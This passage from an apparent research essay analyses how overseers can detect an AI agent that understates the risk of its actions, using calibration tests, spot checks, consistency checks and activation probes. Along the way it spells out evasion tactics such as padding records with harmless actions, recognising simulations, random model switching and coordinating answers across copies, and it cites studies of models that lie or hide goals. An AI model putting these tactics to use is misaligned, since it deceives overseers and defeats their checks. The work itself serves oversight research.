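The tester can also require the expert to name a date by which they will know enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) show in *Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations* that this works for the standard processes used in statistics. Feinberg and Lambert (2015), in *Mostly calibrated*, accept a test that wrongly fails a true expert for a small set of processes. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) test several forecasters together, checking whether each is calibrated given the others' forecasts. A true expert always passes this test, and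 false experts fail it for all but a small set of processes.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) replaces the test with a contract. The expert receives a fee, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. In the paper's example, two theories each give a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert who runs a pilot study pays the penalty 37.5% of the time, while a charlatan who finds both theories equally plausible pays it 50% of the time. With a large enough penalty, every expert accepts the contract and some charlatans refuse it.

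This contract does not work for rare harms. If every plausible theory puts the chance of harm below 50%, the expert will name harm as the least likely outcome whatever the pilot study finds. The study is then worth nothing to the expert, and the contract cannot distinguish the expert from a charlatan.

### A forecaster who knows the truth

These theorems show that a good calibration record is poor evidence that an agent has reported what it knows. But they are about forecasters who know nothing and want to look competent, while an agent that shades its estimates knows something and wants approval, which is harder to get than a pass. To pass by the running-total method, the agent would have to forecast harm some of the time and lose approval in those cases.

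*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies what an informed forecaster can gain. The forecaster knows the true probability each time and benefits from the decisions that follow. The decision maker takes the forecasts at face value as long as the forecaster passes a calibration test, and penalizes the forecaster in every period when it is failing the test.

They proved that the forecaster can merge high and low probabilities into one figure, as long as that figure is right on average. In their example, the true chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% fails, but one who mixes forecasts of 60% and 40% in the right proportions passes, although those forecasts are much less informative than the true probabilities.

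Calibration tests can catch an agent that reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 when all its actions carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, because no mixture of those actions averages 1 in 10,000. But suppose that for each such action the agent also takes nine with no risk at all. If it reports 1 in 10,000 for all ten, the overseer approves every action, including the one with ten times the threshold risk. Calibration tests won't detect the misreporting, because the average is exactly right. An agent with too few harmless actions could pad its record by requesting permission for trivial ones.

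The penalty must be large relative to the stake, or the forecaster may prefer to fail. If approval is worth V whether or not harm follows, Jain and Perchet's condition requires a penalty of more than about 3.4 V for each period of failure. This is small compared with the fines in the scoring schemes, but the result applies to the long run. The decision maker must allow some gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, or honest forecasters would fail by chance. After 1,000 actions that each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, an agent might easily have caused anywhere from zero to three harms, so a gap wide enough to protect honest agents would also let the agent pass if it had reported a risk of 1 in 10,000.

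It doesn't help either to drop the calibration test and let the decision maker learn from experience which actions have paid off. Jain and Perchet found that the informed forecaster can do at least as well against a common family of learning methods as under the test, and sometimes better.

### Pooling similar cases

The overseer can counter this kind of merging by sorting actions into classes itself and checking each class separately. In the example above, the risky tenth of the actions might all be database deletions. Harms would then follow about 1 in 1,000 deletions, even though the agent's overall rate was 1 in 10,000. The overseer must define the classes by features it can observe, and it should do so before it sees any outcomes. If the agent chose the classes, it could group dangerous actions with enough harmless ones to hide the risk.

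Smaller classes take longer to test. With 20 classes, the overseer needs about 3,550 actions in each to apply the two-harm rule, or 71,000 in all. If it allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each class, an honest agent has a 64% chance of failing in at least one.

Pooling one-off estimates means combining them across developers. If seven developers each report a 1% annual risk, then over five years (35 developer-years) a two-catastrophe rule would detect a true annual risk of 10% about 88% of the time. But the regulator would learn only that the estimates were too low as a group, so an honest developer whose model really carried a 1% risk would be blamed along with the others.

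A developer can also get around a rule that sets several limits at once by switching between models at random. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a licensing scheme can keep out every non-compliant AI provider without driving away compliant ones only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of each of two harms. One model carries a 1.5 in 10,000 risk of the first harm and none of the second, and another model has the reverse. Each exceeds one limit, but a provider that switches between them at random, using each half the time, carries a 0.75 in 10,000 risk of each harm and complies. A single limit on the average total harm does not have this loophole.

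### Near misses

Serious harm often requires several safeguards to fail, and partial failures are more common than complete ones. Suppose 1 action in 50 leads to a near miss, such as a destructive command that a permission check blocks just in time, and 1 near miss in 20 leads to harm. The overall risk is then 1 in 1,000. If the agent reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 and everyone agrees that 1 near miss in 20 leads to harm, the report implies 1 near miss in 500 actions. The overseer can reject the report after two near misses within 178 actions, with the same error rates as rejecting it after two harms within 3,550 actions.

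The agent can respond by claiming that the last safeguard is stronger than it is. If only 1 near miss in 200 became a harm, frequent near misses would be consistent with an overall risk of 1 in 10,000. Testing that claim by waiting for harms takes about 71 near misses, or 3,550 actions, which is as many actions as if the overseer had ignored near misses. Counting near misses saves time only if the overseer can establish the strength of the last safeguard some other way, for instance by triggering it deliberately.

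According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, reactor operators must report certain events, and the agency's staff screen the reports for possible precursors to core damage. For an event such as a loss of outside power, the staff calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. For broken equipment, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the equipment was out of service. They use the agency's own plant models for events that an earlier inspection process has not assessed. An event generally counts as a precursor if the calculated probability or increase reaches 1 in a million, as important at 1 in 10,000 and as significant at 1 in 1,000.

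The NRC received 165 event reports in 2024, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Staff selected 24 events for analysis and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a failed emergency generator, for which the operator had filed no event report. One of the ten was a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant. The NRC estimated that this event had a 4 in a million chance of leading to core damage.

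Hunter counted 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. A simple count of near misses can therefore be misleading, and concealing those two events would have hidden most of the recorded risk. The NRC has mandatory reporting, inspectors and its own models to guard against concealment. An overseer that relies on an AI agent to report its own near misses still depends on the agent's honesty, and an agent that understates its risk also has a reason to leave out near misses.

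### Simulated trials

Simulation can supply thousands of outcomes without real harm. A developer could run the disputed action 3,550 times in a copy of the environment and apply the two-harm rule. The developer would need about 30,000 runs with no harms to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

A simulation underestimates risk if it omits some of the ways an action can go wrong. Suppose an agent reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. If the simulation reproduces failures that account for half of the true risk, it will show a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is still far above the reported figure. If those failures account for only a tenth, it will show 1 in 10,000, which matches the false report, and more runs will only increase confidence in the wrong number. The agent could also recognise the simulation and behave more carefully there than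 in real use.

An overseer can use trials to move the burden of proof to the agent or its developer. In one of Singh and colleagues' schemes, a provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value grows, up to a cap, as evidence of compliance accumulates. A non-compliant provider cannot expect to earn back its fee. They tested this on two image classifiers trained on photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appeared over water. The licence for the classifier that relied on the background did not earn back the fee of 15, while the licence for the one that relied on it less reached the cap of 250.

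When harms are rare, the value of such a licence would grow slowly. Suppose the agent claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 and must rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. Each harmless trial then raises the licence's value by about 0.09%, and one harm cuts it by 90%. The value grows twentyfold after about 3,330 harmless trials in a row. An agent with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 72% chance of completing that many trials without a harm, and one with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 has less than a 4% chance.

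### Spot checks and penalties

Running thousands of trials for every report would be expensive, so an overseer might investigate only a random sample and punish any shading it finds. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analyzed the economics of deterring crime. A government can spend more on detection, which makes punishment more likely, or it can make the punishment larger.

If the agent keeps the approval value V even after the overseer finds that it shaded, the penalty needed to deter shading must exceed V divided by the chance of exposure. That chance is the share of reports the overseer checks multiplied by the chance that a check reveals shading. The table gives the penalties at which the agent breaks even.

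| Share of reports checked | Penalty if checks always expose shading | Penalty if checks expose it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 V | 12.5 V |
| 1 in 20 | 20 V | 50 V |
| 1 in 100 | 100 V | 250 V |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 V | 2,500 V |

These penalties are far smaller than the 10,000 V fine an overseer would need if it could punish the agent only after a harm. They can be this small only if the check establishes the risk itself, because an investigator who only confirmed that an action had caused no harm would clear a shading agent 999 times in 1,000.

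Mistaken checks also penalize honest agents. Suppose each check has 510 simulated runs and the overseer punishes the agent after a single simulated harm. The overseer then catches a true risk of 1 in 1,000 about 40% of the time and wrongly punishes 5% of agents whose risk really is 1 in 10,000. If the penalty is set to deter shading, an honest agent expects to lose 12.5% of V to false accusations. Checking less often doesn't reduce this loss, because rarer checks require larger penalties. With 3,550 runs and punishment only after two harms, the expected loss falls to about 6%. A few thorough checks may therefore be better than many quick ones.

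An overseer can also reward reporters for correcting themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of having offenders report their own acts: the authority saves the cost of detecting them, and the offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Suppose the overseer checks 1 report in 20, always finds shading and fines it 30 V. A developer that shaded then expects to lose 1.5 V. If the overseer accepts 1.4 V from any developer that corrects its report before a check, the developer does better by correcting it, but would have done better still by reporting honestly from the start. The correction also gives the overseer a chance to stop a dangerous action before it does harm.

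A developer's limited ability to pay again limits how well penalties can deter shading. If a launch is worth a tenth of everything the developer owns, the largest possible penalty is 10 times the launch's value, so the overseer must check more than 1 report in 10 even if every check detects shading. If checks detect it only 40% of the time, the overseer must check more than 1 in 4. With only a few releases a year, a regulator could reasonably check every one.

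Spot checks also strengthen the threat of losing future approvals. Suppose the overseer checks 1 report in 20, always detects shading in the reports it checks, and revokes permission after a failed check. The agent then needs to expect only a little over 20 further approvals of equal value for honesty to be the better choice, instead of about 10,000.

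## Consistency checks on stated probabilities

An overseer can also test an agent's figures against each other, without waiting for outcomes or running an investigation. Probabilities of related events must obey the laws of probability. If an agent puts the chance of losing data this week at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of losing data this month at 1 in 2,000, at least one figure is wrong.

### The main checks

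Most checks compare two or three answers.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 100% | Harm 10%, no harm 95% |
| Conjunction | Two events together are never likelier than either one alone | Server fails 1%, server fails and data are lost 2% |
| Time | A longer period is never safer than a shorter one | Harm this week 1 in 1,000, this month 1 in 2,000 |
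| Conditioning | The chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A | Near miss 1 in 50, harm after a near miss 1 in 20, both 1 in 10,000 |

Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, follows from the conditioning rule.

Researchers measure how badly a set of answers breaks these rules by treating each probability as the price of a bet. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. A trader can sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. This guaranteed profit, or arbitrage, measures the inconsistency. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when no such profit is possible. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies this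 result to AI forecasts.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses a logarithmic version that is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 100%. In the paper, a check fails if the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, about what a trader could make from a forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

### How often language models fail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such tests for AI systems whose answers people cannot verify. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants, scored each violation from 0 to 1, and called scores above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation check on 11% of question pairs and Bayes' rule on 59% of question sets. Its forecasts were badly out of order on 16% of questions about totals that can only move one way,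 such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest by a given year. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on every check. When the researchers reworded questions, randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

Paleka and colleagues expanded the method to ten checks and ran them on forecasters built from eight models. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and the conditioning check on 41%, even though nobody had given it a reason to lie.

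On the website questions, forecasters with smaller conditioning violations had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. For negation violations, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles, so some checks are weak indicators of accuracy. Part of the relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

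Newer models tend to be more consistent. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the chances of 14 overlapping outcomes for a stock's next-day return, asking each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less but put the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

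In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on questions that depended on a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful. Each model estimated the chance of an event directly, and separately gave the figures Potash needed to calculate it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated estimates differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Within every model, larger gaps between the two estimates tended to accompany larger errors, partly because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be near the truth.

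Recent models still often fail other checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, broke the conjunction rule on at most 10% of English questions, but put probabilities in the wrong order on 28 to 33% of items where the probability should move steadily with a dose. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common calibration methods did not reduce such violations.

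Making answers consistent doesn't by itself make them much more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system and moved them to the nearest consistent set. This removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking another language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but made the score 4% worse. They also trained a model to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind them, which improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. An AI system could likewise pass a consistency check by adjusting its estimates without making them more accurate.

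### Why uniform shading passes

Suppose an agent divides every small risk by ten before stating it. The risk it states for a month is still at least as high as the risk it states for a week, and its stated risk of two failures together is still no higher than its stated risk of either one.

The negation check is barely affected when an agent understates a small risk tenfold. If the agent reports a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and, in another session, honestly puts the chance of no harm at 99.9%, the two figures add up to 99.91%. Under the formula that Paleka and colleagues use, the guaranteed profit is about 0.0005, a twentieth of their cut-off. A forecaster who gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 52% chance would score about the same.

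An overseer can make the gap more visible by comparing log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A tenfold understatement of a small risk is a gap of 2.3 on this scale, while the average gaps in Potash's experiment ranged from 0.08 to 0.37. But Potash used events with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, because models pass trivially near 0 and 100%. Potash also treated any answer below 1% as 1%, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would count as the same answer. It is therefore unclear how steady an honest model's answers would be at the probabilities that matter here.

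A question that ties a small risk to a large one can expose uniform shading. For example, the overseer could ask for the chance of at least one harm in 3,000 similar actions. If each action carries an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, the honest answer is 95%. If the agent has shaded each risk to 1 in 10,000, its report implies a chance of at most 30%, however the risks are related, because the chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. An agent that shades only small risks would still answer 95%, which contradicts its own report.

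### When evidence turns a small risk into a large one

Bayes' rule creates the same kind of link for a single action. Suppose an agent wants to migrate a database, and the migration will destroy data if the backup is corrupt. The agent believes the chance of a corrupt backup is 1 in 1,000. A diagnostic alarm always sounds for a corrupt backup and sounds for 1 in 1,000 good ones, so an alarm is 1,000 times more likely if the backup is corrupt.

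Out of a million backups, the agent should expect 1,000 to be corrupt, all of which set off the alarm. About 1,000 of the good ones also set it off. So a backup that sets off the alarm has about a 50% chance of being corrupt. If only 1 in 10,000 backups were corrupt, there would be 100 true alarms for every 1,000 false ones, and the chance would be about 9%.

The overseer can ask for the initial risk, the alarm's reliability and the risk after an alarm in three separate sessions. *BASIL* (2025), a method for studying whether models agree with users too readily, collects the same kinds of quantities separately and compares the stated final probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives. If an agent falsely reports an initial risk of 1 in 10,000 but answers the other two questions honestly, it will put the risk after an alarm at 50%, while Bayes' rule gives 9% from its other two answers.

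Capable models can do the arithmetic, so a mismatch this large would be hard to explain as a calculation error. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gave six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, base rates of 1 to 30% and the accuracy of a test. Their direct answers were almost exactly right. Smaller models did much worse when the numbers were embedded in a story. GPT-4o mini was off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 30. An overseer would therefore need to measure the agent's usual error on harmless problems of the same form.

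To avoid the contradiction, the agent has to misstate one of the other two figures as well. It could say that the risk after an alarm is 9%. It gains nothing from this directly, since 9% is still far above the approval threshold. The claim is also easy to test, because the overseer can stop the migration whenever the alarm sounds and inspect the backup. If the overseer inspects nine backups after alarms and rejects the 9% figure when at least three are corrupt, it will catch the false figure 91% of the time and wrongly reject a true one 4% of the time.

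The agent could instead claim that the alarm sounds for only 1 in 10,000 good backups. An alarm would then be 10,000 times more likely if the danger were real, which makes an initial risk of 1 in 10,000 consistent with a 50% risk after an alarm. An agent that divided every small probability by ten, including false alarm rates, would arrive at this answer without planning to. The overseer can test the claim without putting data at risk by running the alarm on backups known to be good. Under the earlier two-harm rule, with false alarms in place of harms, two false alarms within about 3,550 runs would be enough to reject the claim.

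Testing the 9% figure is slow because an alarm this informative must be rare. In the example, the alarm sounds for about 1 in 500 backups, so nine alarms take about 4,500 migrations, more than the two-harm rule required. But the overseer can discover the understatement without letting any harm happen. The overseer can also use old alarm records if the backups in them were about as likely to be corrupt as the agent's.

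This works much less well for a new kind of catastrophe. A developer might state how much more likely a worrying test result would be if its model were dangerous, but nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous to check that figure against. The developer could then understate both the risk and the strength of the evidence. An agent could also give consistent answers by reasoning throughout as if the initial risk were 1 in 10,000. The overseer would then have to compare those answers with outside facts, another forecaster's estimate, or signs in the agent's internal activations of what it believes.

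### Asking with and without a stake

In another check, the overseer asks the agent to estimate the same risk twice, changing only what the estimate will affect. In one session, the agent's permission to act depends on its figure. In the other, the overseer presents the same evidence but says that someone else has already made the decision. An honest agent should give about the same figure both times.

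Experimental evidence suggests that a stake can change a model's answer. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model act as an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They told the model its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own ability. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own chances, the incentive made its reports less accurate and less informative.

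*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for such comparisons. One prompt pressures a model to make a false statement, and separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. The method counts a lie only if the statement under pressure contradicts a stable neutral answer. If the neutral answers disagree, it records that the model has no belief. Among ten models from early 2025 or earlier, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The questions concerned known facts, so an overseer would have to adapt the method to probabilities, where small differences between answers are normal.

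A consistency check can also vary the size of the stake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses prompts that differ only in the announced penalty for a wrong answer. A model should abstain more often as the penalty rises, but its stated confidence in a given answer should not change. An overseer could apply the same design to risk reports by varying how much the agent gains from approval.

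Separate sessions matter for all these checks because an agent that sees the related questions together can adjust its answers to fit. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model can do this with simple arithmetic. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 stock questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Sessions without shared memory prevent an agent from agreeing on a cover story with its copies, for example about which safeguard makes an action safe, but the copies can still follow the same rule. If every copy divides every risk by ten, whether or not permission is at stake, their answers will match.

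The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose is supposed to give answers that do not depend on their consequences. A stake-varying check can reveal a failure of that property, but not a distortion that is the same in every setting. This gap is serious because training could produce such a distortion. The agent may also recognise the question without a stake as a test and give the lower figure there too.

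A developer can reconcile its figures before submitting them, so a regulator has less opportunity to ask related questions separately. But the regulator could interview engineers individually, or compare the risk stated in a launch application with the figure the company used internally to decide how many staff to assign to incident response. Any discrepancy would need explaining, although employees may disagree about the risk.

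### False alarms from ordinary prompt sensitivity

Honest models also change their answers when irrelevant details change. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less consistent. A note expressing optimism and one giving a gut feeling of 70% had the largest effects. A note that the person had invested savings in the company also raised inconsistency, so mentioning a stake can change a model's answer even when the model itself has nothing to gain.

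Repeating a question does not always reduce inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so its inconsistency was mostly not random. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and found inconsistencies that persisted across them in four of the seven models. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities. The sum of its probabilities for a question and its negation differed from 100% by an average of 6.4 percentage points, about five times what random variation between repeats would produce. Jev also gives probabilities to only two decimal places, so it could not express a risk of 1 in 1,000 (0.001).

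An overseer can reduce false alarms by first measuring how much an agent's answers vary when nothing is at stake. In Claude Haiku 5.5, the least stable model Potash tested, rewording moved the gap between the two routes by about 0.64 in log-odds. If single risk reports varied that much, a tenfold understatement would stand out in a single pair of questions, one asked with a stake and one without. The overseer would need about 14 pairs to detect a twofold understatement 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate.

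More pairs won't remove an effect that comes from mentioning the stake. To tell that effect apart from shading, the overseer can add a version in which a high figure earns permission. If the agent is only reacting to the mention of permission, its answer should move the same way in both versions. If it is shading, it will report a lower risk when low figures earn permission and a higher one when high figures do. The evidence about the action must stay the same in every version, since a new detail could give an honest agent a reason to change its estimate.

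Even with these controls, a failed check is weak grounds for a penalty. An overseer that penalized o1-mini for each failed negation check would have done so on more than half the questions. It makes more sense to use the checks to choose which reports to investigate. Related questions are easy to ask, and if shaded reports fail more often than honest ones, spot-checking reports that failed will expose more shading than spot-checking the same number at random.

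## Looking for beliefs inside the model

An agent that misreports every small risk by the same factor can pass many consistency checks, because these checks only compare its answers with each other. An overseer with access to the model's internals can look for what the model believes. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as lists of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer before producing the next token. If the activations encode the agent's believed risk, the overseer could compare it with the reported risk.

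In the running example, the auditor would have to find an internal estimate near 1 in 1,000 in an agent that states 1 in 10,000. The auditor would also have to show that the estimate is the agent's own rather than a figure it has read, and that the estimate affects what the agent does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an ideal "thought logging" system that records as many of an AI system's beliefs and other attitudes as possible. A risk audit needs only one entry from such a log, but the entry must include a probability.

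As of December 2026, no study appears to have compared a model's stated probability of harm with an internal one. Researchers have mostly looked for outright falsehoods, using *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true.

### How a probe works

Researchers usually train a probe on statements they already know to be honest or false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations for *Telling FIBS*, half of which contain a false statement by the AI assistant. The false statement typically contradicts something earlier in the conversation. For example, the assistant may give a wrong answer and then say it answered accurately.

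They ran each conversation through the model they wanted to monitor and saved its activations, h. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b until false statements score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. The model doesn't change. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained larger probes that combine many tokens and layers.

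To use the probe, an auditor picks a score threshold that only a small share of honest statements, such as 2%, exceed. This share is the false alarm rate. After a new statement, the auditor can add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No", and compare the probe's scores for the two answers.

### What the newest probes detect

Hollinsworth and colleagues first tested whether probes could spot AI agents that were secretly working on a side task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, meaning it scored a randomly chosen sabotage step higher than a randomly chosen innocent one 98.7% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. But an AI monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7%, so the probe added little on this test.

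A false risk report is more like a lie about the model's own goals, because the text alone doesn't show that either is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probe on such lies using eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One version steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs. It lied when it denied this goal and was honest when it denied goals it did not have. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest denials.

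Among the other eight versions, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five, 81% and 83% for two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one trained to underperform at maths. A much simpler method did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. It involves asking the model whether it responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and to denying a lie. The researchers kept only lies that showed in the model's written reasoning, so detection may be worse for lies that don't appear there.

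Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had built most of these models at the UK AI Security Institute and got much weaker results. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, on which guessing would score 0.5. Their two probing methods scored 0.85 and 0.81 when a prompt told models to lie, but 0.52 and 0.65 on 13 models trained to lie. The later success of Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that the activations held more information than these probes could extract.

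A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate at strict thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 97.9% but detected only 57% of the runs with falsified claims at a 2% false alarm rate, and 19% at 1%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from a different model, Google's Gemini. It was therefore detecting signs of falsification in the text, and a bare risk figure may contain none. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, so rates measured in experiments may not hold in real use.

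### How many flags would be right

Suppose an overseer runs a probe on 10,000 risk reports, including 100 shaded ones, and the rates from the Bird Labs test carry over. The probe flags 94 of the shaded reports (94%) and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones (2%). Only 94 of the 292 flags, or 32%, are correct. A flag multiplies the odds that a report is shaded by 47 (94% divided by 2%), but those odds start at only 1 to 99.

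With a detection rate of 19% and a false alarm rate of 1%, 16% of flags would be right. If only 1 report in 1,000 is shaded, less than 5% of flags would be right even at the Bird Labs rates. Flags therefore become less reliable as an overseer deters more shading.

An overseer that punished every flag in the main example would punish about two honest reporters for each one that shaded. As with failed consistency checks, it would do better to use the flags to choose which reports to investigate. If it investigated all 292 flagged reports and each investigation established the true risk, a shaded report would have a 94% chance of exposure, and a penalty slightly above the approval value V would deter shading. If it picked 292 reports at random, the chance would be about 3% and the penalty would have to exceed 34 V. The weaker probe, with about 118 flags, would cut the required penalty from about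 85 V under random selection to a little over 5 V. These reductions are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how often a probe catches shaded probabilities.

### From latent knowledge to blind audits

An influential early attempt to read a model's knowledge came from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They did not tell their probe which statements were true. Instead, they wrote out each yes-or-no question with both answers and searched for a way of reading the activations that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1. This is the negation check, applied to activations instead of stated answers. A probe that always gave 50% would pass, so they also penalized the smaller of the two probabilities. If the probe gives p₁ to "Yes" and p₂ to "No", the method minimises

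[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues added wrong answers to the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%.

The penalty on the smaller probability makes sense for facts but not for risks. It pushes every reading towards a definite "yes" or "no", so "this action will cause harm" would come out as "no" whether the agent believed the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

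In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained probes to detect deception. According to Cooney and colleagues, the method pairs factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive and trains a probe to tell the two situations apart. Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code did not set the threshold as the paper described. When they corrected this, detection on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

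In these experiments, researchers knew what kind of lie they were looking for. In a blind audit, investigators must discover what a model is hiding. Marks and co-authors ran one in 2025 on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise with ten models in which one team looked for deliberate underperformance. Several techniques that looked promising, including probes, were tried only after the exercise, when the answers were known, so their results are much weaker evidence.

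Auditors also use *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to reproduce each pattern of activations in a model by combining as few features as possible from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics, and researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it most. An auditor then runs the model on test prompts and looks for active features that seem out of place.

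Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They ran each model on 50 general prompts, took the 50 most active sparse autoencoder features at each token, and discarded tokens where the features had no common theme. An AI investigator received the results, chatted with the model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. With the most successful tool, it succeeded in 58%. That tool used another AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue, and did not use the target's internals.

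Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. In another case, the investigator saw features about competitive programming but didn't discover that the model was cheating on programming tests. An auditor checking a risk report would at least know what to look for, but a feature for danger might be active whenever the agent considers a danger, whatever probability it assigns.

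*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that researchers implant these hidden behaviours with narrow training, so it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also find behaviours that arise naturally.

### From plain lies to shaded probabilities

A probe trained on lies about facts may miss a probability estimate that the model has deliberately skewed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

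An overseer can reduce this mismatch by asking the agent to confirm a plain statement, such as "The chance of harm is no more than 1 in 10,000." If the agent believes the chance is 1 in 1,000, agreeing is a straightforward lie. Researchers could also create shaded reports for which the true risk is known. Arghal and colleagues told a model its true chance of success before asking for its confidence. A similar experiment could tell a model that the risk is 1 in 1,000, give it a reason to report a lower number, and train a probe on the resulting honest and shaded reports.

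Such a probe might still fail when the agent has worked out the risk for itself. Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues give some reason for optimism. They trained their probes mainly on statements that contradicted the visible text, but the probes also detected lies about goals that the text did not reveal.

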